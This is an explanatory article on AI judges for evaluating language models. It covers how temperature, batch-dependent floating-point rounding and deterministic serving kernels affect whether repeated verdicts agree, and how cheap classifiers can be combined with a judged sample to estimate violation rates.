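# AI judges for evaluating language models: reproducible verdicts, and cheap classifiers combined with a judged sample

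## What an AI judge does and what can differ between two runs

Evaluators of language models often have more text to grade than people can read. For example, a developer may collect a hundred thousand of a chatbot's answers to find out how often it gives dangerous advice, and a keyword search will not sort them reliably. Evaluators usually handle this with an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Its verdict may be pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two outputs. Much of the literature calls the method "LLM-as-a-judge" or uses the term "autograders". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

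*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) notes that in safety work a pass or fail may decide whether a model goes into use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations, which come before any internal use of the model. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because graders, policies and datasets change. The grading standard alone can change a published rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, with most of the gap in questions about illegal drugs. Anthropic graded conservatively on purpose, and many of the flagged answers actively discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail, so a laxer rubric would have produced a higher rate from the same answers.

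### From rubric to verdict

A judge's prompt needs at least a grading standard, called a rubric, and the output to grade. It usually also includes the request that the output answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines a rubric as a set of discrete scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. A pass/fail judge needs only two levels. For example, an answer to a harmful request fails if it contains steps that would help someone carry out the harmful act, and passes if it refuses or stays general. The guide recommends AI judges for items whose answers a program cannot check.

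An evaluator can give the judge a reference answer to compare the output with, and can ask for written reasoning before the verdict. Zheng and colleagues tested both by giving GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with answers from two weaker models, in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt, in 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 3 when it included a reference solution. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when given the question alone but made a mistake when also shown the faulty answers. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence of the size of the effect today, but they show that a judge's errors can come from the set-up as well as from the model's ability.

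The same paper set out the three formats that most later work uses:

- In **single-output scoring** the judge sees one output and returns a score or a pass/fail.
- In **pairwise comparison** it sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- In **grading against a reference** it also gets a model answer. An evaluator can combine this with either of the other formats.

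Pairwise comparison can detect differences too small to show up in single scores, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, though Zheng and colleagues expected scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. A judge forced to choose may also pick a winner between answers it rates almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge closely matched answers to 29 tasks, fifty times each. The judges kept picking winners, although their own average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale.

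To count how many outputs break a rule, an evaluator needs single-output grading, with or without a reference, because both outputs in a pair could break the rule whichever one the judge prefers.

### Temperature and the choice of the next token

A language model writes its verdict as it writes everything else, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score a_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

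p_i = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

The probability of token i is proportional to exp(a_i / T), and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the judge has to answer with one word, and on a borderline output "pass" scores 2.00, "fail" scores 1.98, and every other token scores far lower. At T = 1 the probability of "pass" is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.02)), or 0.505, which is close to a coin toss. At T = 0.1, dividing by T turns the gap of 0.02 into 0.2, and the probability rises to 0.55. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest score, and the verdict is always "pass".

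A low temperature is therefore a much weaker guarantee than zero. On this output, where the two scores differ by 0.02, two runs disagree half the time at T = 1, 49.5% of the time at T = 0.1, and about one time in five at T = 0.01. With a gap of 4, they disagree 3.5% of the time at T = 1 and almost never at T = 0.1. The effect of temperature on a whole evaluation depends on how many of its outputs have nearly equal scores. Even with greedy decoding, two runs can disagree on this output, because rounding differences in the computation can reverse a gap of 0.02.

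*The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to verdicts instead of tokens. Temperature never changes which verdict has the highest score, only how sharply the probabilities favour it, so the paper concludes that temperature should mostly affect reproducibility and affect average accuracy less. That argument fits a one-word answer best. A judge that reasons first samples hundreds of tokens before it reaches the verdict, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different argument, and so to different scores for "pass" and "fail". The chance of a pass is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the judge might have written.

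Evaluators do not always choose the temperature. Tamba found that aisev, the open-source evaluation software of Japan's AI safety institute, called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied.

### Same verdict, same rate, right verdict

Someone who runs an evaluation twice may want to know whether each output gets the same verdict again, whether the overall rate stays the same, and whether the verdicts are right. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. Suppose three judges each grade the same ten outputs twice, and people have labelled only outputs 1 and 2 as violations.

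| | Fails in run 1 | Fails in run 2 | Same verdicts? | Rate of fails | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | No | 20%, 20% | 8, 8 |
| Judge B | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | Yes | 30%, 30% | 5, 5 |
| Judge C | 1, 2 | 1 | No | 20%, 10% | 10, 9 |

Judge A reports the correct rate in both runs, even though it changes its verdict on two outputs and misses a violation. Judge B gives the same verdicts in both runs but is wrong on half the outputs. Judge C's verdicts are the most accurate of the three, although its rate changes the most between runs.

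Run-to-run variation is the difference between repeated verdicts on the same input under the same settings. An evaluator can reduce its effect by repeating the call and taking the average or the majority. For example, if judge C marks output 2 as failing more often than not, the majority verdict will be correct given enough repeats. Judge B's mistakes are systematic error, which remains however many times the evaluator repeats the call. Only a comparison with an outside standard, usually human labels, reveals it.

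Two runs of a judge repeat the same measurement only if the input and settings are identical. Yagubyan defines one trial by the question, the answers, the prompt template and the settings, which include the judge model, the temperature and the order of the answers. Generating new answers from the evaluated model therefore makes a different measurement. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which used one judge model throughout, found that the flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 5.1% to 23.6% as its temperature went from 0 to 1. Storing the model's outputs once and grading the stored copies removes this source of change.

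An overall rate is usually steadier than the individual verdicts, because independent flips between runs largely cancel out. Suppose that 100,000 outputs include 1,500 clear violations and 1,000 borderline cases, and that each borderline case has a 50% chance of failing on each run. About 500 verdicts will change between two runs, but both runs will have about 2,000 fails. The totals will typically differ by about 22, which changes the rate by about 0.02 percentage points. If the provider updates the judge model between runs, many borderline verdicts may move in the same direction, and those changes won't cancel out.

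*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found that changing the judge affected model rankings more than rerunning the same judge. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero, compared the answers of ten models with those of a fixed baseline, and did this ten times. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, its verdicts had a flip rate of 4.9%. The group of leading models stayed the same in every rerun, though neighbours in the middle of the ranking could swap places. Ayyagari also used public standings and similar evidence to list 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to rank above the other. Twelve of these expected orderings held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held under every judge that graded them. When two judges consistently disagree about which model is better, at least one has a systematic error that rerunning it would not reveal.

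Scores behave similarly. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature zero to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between the average score and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. Averaging five scores removed much of the noise, so a single score at the highest temperature would presumably have correlated less well.

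A highly repeatable judge can still be biased. One that always picked the first answer, for example, would give the same verdict every time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero on pairs of answers shown in both orders. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured one position, departing by 0.192 and 0.125 from the even split that swapping the answers should produce. Repeatable verdicts can also disagree with human labels. Li and colleagues found that one open model, at a temperature of 0.01, had a consistency of 1.00 in pairwise comparison but agreed with the human labels 59% of the time.

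### A worked example: 100,000 outputs

The remaining problem is cost, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. An evaluator has stored 100,000 outputs of a model and wants to estimate what share of them break a safety rule. A good judge would mark 2,000 of them (2%) as violations if it graded them all, but the evaluator does not know this figure.

Each judge call costs $0.05, a realistic price for a strong model. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article on DeepLearning.AI, lists Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so a call that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 400 costs $0.03 plus $0.02. If longer reasoning raised the output to 2,000 tokens, the same call would cost $0.13. At $0.05 per call, judging everything once costs $5,000, and judging it five times to average out run-to-run variation would cost $25,000.

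The evaluator also has a cheap classifier, a fast scorer that costs $0.0002 per call and can grade all the outputs for $20. Its flags match the judge's verdicts only in part:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge would mark as violation | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Judge would not | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,540 | 95,460 | 100,000 |

A grader's sensitivity is the share of actual positives it flags, here 1,600 of 2,000, or 80%. Its specificity is the share of actual negatives it does not flag, here 95,060 of 98,000, or 97%. Both figures treat the judge's verdict as the truth, though the judge may also be wrong.

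With a specificity of 97%, the classifier wrongly flags 3% of the outputs without a violation. These outputs are so numerous that the false flags outnumber the violations the classifier catches, and only 35% of its flags are correct by the judge's standard. An evaluator who counted flags would report a violation rate of 4.54%, more than twice the judge's figure. This error is systematic, so neither a rerun nor another million outputs of the same kind would shrink it.

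The judge could instead grade a random sample. Grading 1,000 outputs would cost $50, and the sample would contain about 20 violations, though by chance it could contain 15 or 26. The standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a rate p and a sample of n outputs, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.44 percentage points for a rate of 2% in this sample. Four times as many judge calls would halve it. The classifier's rate has no sampling error because it covers every output, but it is 2.54 percentage points too high. The two can be combined by using the judged sample to correct the classifier's rate.

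## Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict

Temperature zero does not guarantee the same verdict because the judge's token scores change slightly between runs. These changes begin as rounding errors, and their size depends on what else the server is processing at the time.

### How other people's requests change the scores

A computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1004 to 1000, adds the second 4, and rounds to 1000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8 and then 1008, which rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Horace He, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced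 102 different totals.

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a sum just large enough to round the total up to about 1.0078, the next value after 1 that BF16 can hold. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each rounds away. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total.

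The order of addition depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Servers group requests into batches to keep all the cores busy on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models. When the batch is large, each core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. When it is small, many cores would be idle, so the software may split a row of 100 numbers into five pieces of 20, give each piece to a different core, and add the five partial sums at the end. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition, which can change the last digits of the result. A small program called a kernel carries out each such operation on the GPU, and serving software often switches to a different kernel when the batch size changes.

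Batch size in turn depends on traffic. A judge call may share its batch with dozens of other users' requests at a busy hour and with only two at night. The number of other requests affects the rounding, though their content does not affect the verdict. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured the effect on SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Under greedy decoding, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), also warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs across calls at temperature zero.

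A small change in the scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the borderline case from the previous section, "pass" scored 2.00 and "fail" 1.98. Lowering "pass" by 0.03, to 1.97, makes "fail" the highest-scoring token, so greedy decoding returns the opposite verdict. That change is only a few rounding steps, since neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart just below 2 and 0.016 apart just above it. If "pass" led by 4, the same change would not alter the verdict. Temperature zero therefore removes most of the randomness. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, describes the remaining randomness as limited to the few items on which the model scores two options almost equally.

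### Why thread timing is not the main cause

Many explanations attribute this problem to parallel computing in general. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if each thread adds its result to a running total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition is random. GPUs do have an operation that works this way, called the atomic add. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* presents both this explanation and He's correction of it.

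A simple test by He is evidence against this explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits every time, even though the multiplication is parallel and rounds throughout. The kernels that language models use to produce text almost never need atomic adds, because they can split a sum into fixed pieces and combine them in a fixed order with little loss of speed. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore return the same outputs. The outputs look random to each user because they also depend on other users' requests, which the user can't see.

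One exception is a step in LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of extra weights. *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for vLLM, the other leading open-source serving program, lists this step as normally using atomic adds, so a judge fine-tuned with LoRA could also vary for the traditional reason.

Because batching is the main cause of the variation, people who run a judge on their own hardware can remove most of it by sending requests one at a time. This would not help if the main cause were thread timing. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) confirms that turning off dynamic batching makes outputs repeatable but serving much slower.

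### What happens after one token changes

A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a single changed token can change the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That first split separated only 8 answers from the rest, so most of the variety must have come from later points where the top tokens were almost equally likely.

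Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, repeated them at a load of six requests per second, and compared the outputs token by token. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some outputs matched for all 512. After the first difference, most outputs had almost no further run of matching tokens. This comparison overstates the change in meaning, because one extra token shifts every later token by one position even if the rest of the text is the same. Two judge explanations can differ at nearly every position and still end in the same verdict.

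Even so, a judge that reasons before its verdict produces more tokens at which two runs can diverge. If one token in a thousand were close enough to a tie to flip between runs, a judge that answers with a single word would have a 0.1% chance of a flip. The chance of at least one flip would be 33% for a judge that writes 400 tokens, as in the worked example, and 86% for one that writes 2,000. Most of these flips will only change the wording, but some will change the argument. A verdict that looks certain given the reasoning before it may therefore depend on a near-tie several hundred tokens earlier.

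Evidence from other tasks is consistent with this. ICLR Blogposts reports that in code generation at temperature zero, prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning gave more variable results than concise prompts. Yuan and colleagues found that in reasoning models, the two most likely tokens are often very close in probability. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that word.

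### Which probabilities move, and by how much

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) looked at token probabilities, which can change even when the text does not. The researchers ran questions through four open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, 50 times each, with other questions in the same batch. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was similar on all four types of GPU they tried, and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

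The underlying scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability was, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives the same variation more effect near one half. With only two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores moves the leading token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest when p is one half. For the verdict with scores of 2.00 and 1.98, p is 0.505, and if the gap falls by 0.03, p falls by 0.0075, to just below one half. With a gap of 4, p is 0.982 and the same change lowers it by only 0.0005.

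Fu and colleagues recorded token probabilities over 50 runs. For about 90% of them, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% differed by at least 5%. They suggest that an evaluator could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how easily an output could change between runs. This would work best for a judge that gives one-word verdicts, because the probabilities of "pass" and "fail" then show directly how close the decision was.

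Users of a hosted model often cannot see its token probabilities, let alone the batch size. In *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, Messina and Scotta (2026) propose a measure called background temperature that needs only the model's outputs. It is the temperature at which a system whose only randomness came from sampling would vary as much as the real one does at temperature zero. To estimate it for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, they sent 200 questions 100 times each at temperature zero and recorded, for each question, the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then ran a small local model at many temperatures and looked for the temperature that produced the most similar spread of shares.

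The best-matching temperature was 0.05 for one local model and 0.10 for another, so they reported the average, 0.075. Using fewer questions, they estimated 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4. At a temperature of 0.075, two runs choosing between two tokens would disagree 49% of the time if the tokens' scores differ by 0.02, but about 0.25% of the time if they differ by 0.5.

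These figures are rough. The estimate for gpt-4.1-nano doubles when the reference model changes, and all the models tested are now old. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long. Claude Sonnet 4 scored zero because its 100 short answers to each of 30 questions were identical, but all 1,000 answers about Feynman also matched for the first 102 tokens before some diverged. A judge that writes several hundred tokens could therefore vary on a system that scores zero on this test.

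### Changing the hardware or the number format

Batch size is one of several settings that change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models under greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with slightly finer rounding) and FP32. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations for a reasoning model and an ordinary one. AIME'24 has 30 mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500.

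| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Length, BF16 (tokens) | Length, FP32 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 2,774 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0 | 53 | 0 |

The typical deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three answers, since the benchmark has only 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, more than 90% of the reasoning model's outputs diverged at some point in BF16, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. As with the judge verdicts in the previous section, changes in individual outputs largely cancelled out in the average. The variation in output length is harder to dismiss, since each of the 12 configurations is a plausible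 set-up for an evaluation and users pay for every token.

Token probabilities varied more with more GPUs, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs and found more variation with smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues repeated runs on a single GPU and found more with larger ones. Because the setups differ, the results may not contradict each other, but they do not support any rule about which batch size is safest.

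Yuan and colleagues propose finer rounding. FP32 stores 16 more binary digits than BF16, which makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller, so two tokens' scores must be much closer before their order can flip. Only 2.2% of the reasoning model's MATH500 outputs diverged in FP32. Running everything in FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged. Neither method keeps the order of addition constant, so a few very close ties can still flip. For evaluators who can do several runs, the paper also recommends sampling at a temperature above zero, averaging the results and reporting error bars.

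### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition consistent by rewriting the kernels to be batch-invariant, so that a request's result does not depend on which other requests share its batch. Only operations that add up many numbers needed the change. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has three: normalisation (which rescales each row of numbers), matrix multiplication, and attention (in which each new token draws on the earlier ones).

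For normalisation, one core always adds up a whole row, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the server uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, which reduces speed by about 20%. Attention is harder, because its sums grow with the length of the text and a single core would take too long over them. The usual method splits each sum evenly among the cores in use, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four pieces of 250 at one moment and two of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, with the same boundaries under any load.

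With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with vLLM's default kernels. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the default.

Later software reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the group behind SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34%. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The drop was larger on a shared server with 11 requests in progress, where SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in its normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

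The LLM-42 system makes only the chosen requests repeatable. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then rechecks a block of recent tokens, such as 64, in a single pass whose size is fixed so that it always adds numbers in the same order. If the recheck produces the same tokens, the server releases them. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recheck's token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. Checking is fast because a model can process a block of existing tokens much faster than it can generate new ones. More than half of requests never needed a correction. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be repeatable, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the workloads tested, where it was 6% slower. An evaluator whose judge shares a server with ordinary users would gain most from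 this design.

Two other systems from 2026 rely on many fast kernels already giving repeatable results under the right conditions. *CoRun* (2026) notes that most kernels treat a token identically wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape, so it schedules and pads batches to keep the shape constant. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values that the software would otherwise choose according to the batch. On two models running on four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the default settings, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Detent has to tune itself for each type of workload, and settings tuned for the wrong type can be about four times as slow.

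### What vLLM and SGLang offer now

Anyone who runs an open model as a judge can switch on a deterministic mode in vLLM or SGLang. vLLM's mode is still in beta. Its documentation lists the supported chips, which include NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, and the models the developers have tested, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option. Both programs can also make sampling repeatable above temperature zero with a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random draws. A seed alone is not enough, because the probabilities would still shift with the batch.

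Independent tests show that these modes do not yet work equally well for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores bit by bit in recent versions of vLLM and SGLang. The tests varied, among other things, the batch, how the server divided a long prompt, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode produced matching scores in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode did too with one attention kernel, but with another, the scores computed when reading a text differed from those computed when writing it in nearly all comparisons. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both programs had mismatches in every category of comparison. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3.

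Thousands of judge calls may begin with the same rubric, so a server can save time by processing the rubric once and reusing the result. Qin and colleagues tested this reuse on Llama 3.1 8B and found that, in the default modes, the scores matched a fresh computation in only 3 of 14 cases for vLLM and 4 of 14 for SGLang. The first call with a new rubric can therefore produce slightly different scores from later calls, even on a quiet server. These differences need not change a token, and the study did not count changed verdicts. The team's own serving program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they wrote machine-checked proofs that it does so in general, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

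### What exact determinism does not cover

Qin and colleagues define serving as deterministic if, for a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and seed always receive exactly the same scores at every position. A model with new weights is a different judge, even if it keeps the old name. Changing the type of GPU, the number format or the version of the serving software can also change the rounding, and so can changing the number of GPUs in most systems. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removes the dependence on the number of GPUs by adding numbers in the same branching pattern however many GPUs share the work.

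The guarantee also applies only to the exact prompt. An extra space in the rubric gives the model a different input, which can change the verdict, and a deterministic server will then return the new verdict every time.

Evaluators who use a hosted judge control few of these conditions. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) list model version, number format, batching and request routing among the things that can vary even when the prompt stays the same. They note that setting a seed usually cannot remove this variation in a managed service. According to *GYROval*, hosted models currently come with no guarantee of determinism. Some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of zero.

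Even a perfectly deterministic judge can make systematic errors, and setting the temperature to zero can itself shift the overall violation rate. In the previous section's example, 100,000 outputs included 1,500 clear violations and 1,000 borderline cases. Suppose that a judge answers in one word and, in every borderline case, "pass" scores 2.00 and "fail" 1.98. At a temperature of 1, the judge would fail about 495 of the borderline cases and report a rate of 2.0%. At temperature zero, if perfectly deterministic, it would pass all 1,000 and report 1.5% in every run. If "fail" scored slightly higher instead, it would report 2.5%. Greedy decoding gives all the borderline cases the same verdict, even though that verdict has only a 50.5% probability at a temperature of 1, and repeating the run would not reveal how close these cases were.

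## How often judge verdicts change when nothing else does

A judge that grades the same output twice usually returns the same verdict. Most of the variation comes from a minority of outputs for which two verdicts are almost equally likely, so a published flip rate depends heavily on which outputs the researchers chose. It also depends on the temperature, the task and how they measured variation.

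### Measures of variation

The flip rate of one item is the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the commonest one. If the commonest verdict appears n_max times in N runs, then

flip rate = 1 − n_max / N

A judge that passes an output 14 times in 20 and fails it 6 times has a flip rate of 30% on that output. The flip rate cannot exceed 50% with two possible verdicts, or 67% if the judge can also declare a tie.

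For scores, the usual measure is the per-item standard deviation, which describes how far repeated scores of one item typically lie from their own average x̄. With scores x_1 to x_R from R runs, it is

s = √( Σ (x_r − x̄)² / (R − 1) )

Scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Researchers average this standard deviation over all items. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, the ranking of the responses stayed stable as this average grew with temperature, but the responses came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. A one-point error would reorder responses of similar quality much more easily.

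Other studies report how often two runs disagree, or how many items get the same verdict in every run. These figures can be very different for the same judge. The table shows the average value of each measure for an output to which the judge gives a failing verdict with a fixed probability on each independent run.

| Chance of a fail on each run | Long-run flip rate | Two runs disagree | Five runs all agree |
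|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 4% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 59% |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |

A flip rate measured over few runs is also too low on the closest cases, because one verdict will lead by chance. An output with a 50% chance of failing has an average flip rate of 44% over 50 runs, but only 38% over 10.

### Safety verdicts near the boundary

Tamba repeated the grading step of aisev, the Japanese safety-evaluation software that left its grader at the provider's default temperature of 1.0. On items near the line between pass and fail, up to about half of 20 identical runs gave a different verdict from the rest. An evaluator who ran the software once would not have known that the opposite verdict could be about as likely.

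Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba also set top_k, the number of candidate tokens the software may choose from, to 1, which forces greedy decoding and removes the random draw. Even then, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items changed verdict between runs, presumably because of the shifting token scores described in the previous section. The full experiment used 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations.

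All seven items were borderline, so these results do not give a flip rate for a whole evaluation. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are borderline, as in the earlier example. If one or two sevenths of them stayed unstable under greedy decoding, the same fraction as in the seven items, about 140 to 290 verdicts could change between runs, or less than 0.3% of the total. This estimate is rough because it is based on only seven items, but they do show that greedy decoding does not guarantee a stable verdict on the outputs that are hardest to judge.

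Some evaluators no longer have the option. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the temperature setting.

### Close pairs and the order of the answers

Yagubyan measured how often verdicts flip in pairwise comparisons. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1, then 10 times at temperature 0.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
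|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate, temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate, temperature 1 | 46% | 56% |
| Pairs that never flipped, temperature 1 | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean flip rate, temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

The medians are far below the means because a few pairs account for most of the flips. For each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had a flip rate above 20%. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that differed mainly in style or approach, and the judges' average scores for the two sides were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The paper calls this a stress test. An evaluation that compares a strong model with a weak one should produce fewer flips.

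Repeated scores of the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which is more than the average gap between the two answers in a pair. If each answer is scored only once, an 8 against a 9 is therefore weak evidence that one answer is better.

GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate fell from 13.9% to 7.9% at temperature zero, a reduction of less than half. Some of the remaining flips may come from answer order, because the experiment randomised which answer came first in each trial. A deterministic judge that always picks the first of two equally good answers would choose each one about half the time under random order. The study would record a flip rate near 50% for this judge, even though the same input always produced the same verdict.

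Order effects alone could account for most of the flips that remain for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature zero, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The model had a non-zero flip rate on 7 of the 29 pairs, one of them at 50%. Its mean of 7.9% over all 29 pairs implies an average of 33% on those seven. A judge that always picked the first answer would have an average flip rate of about 38% over ten randomly ordered trials. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical variation in the provider's service, which is also possible. The reported figures are not enough to separate the two causes, but comparing flips within each order would separate them.

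The paper also defines answer A in two ways, as the one shown first and as the one written by GPT-4o-mini. Because the order was random, these cannot always be the same answer. If the verdicts were recorded by position, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would appear to flip half the time. Under either definition, the flip rates mix run-to-run variation with the effect of order.

GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell from 13.3% at temperature 1 to 2.8% at temperature zero. A bias toward the first answer would remain at temperature zero, so the fall suggests that most of the flips at temperature 1 came from sampling. Using 10 trials instead of 50 can explain only a little of the fall. Even if every flip had come from pairs where the judge was equally likely to pick either answer, the smaller number of trials would have lowered the rate only to about 11%.

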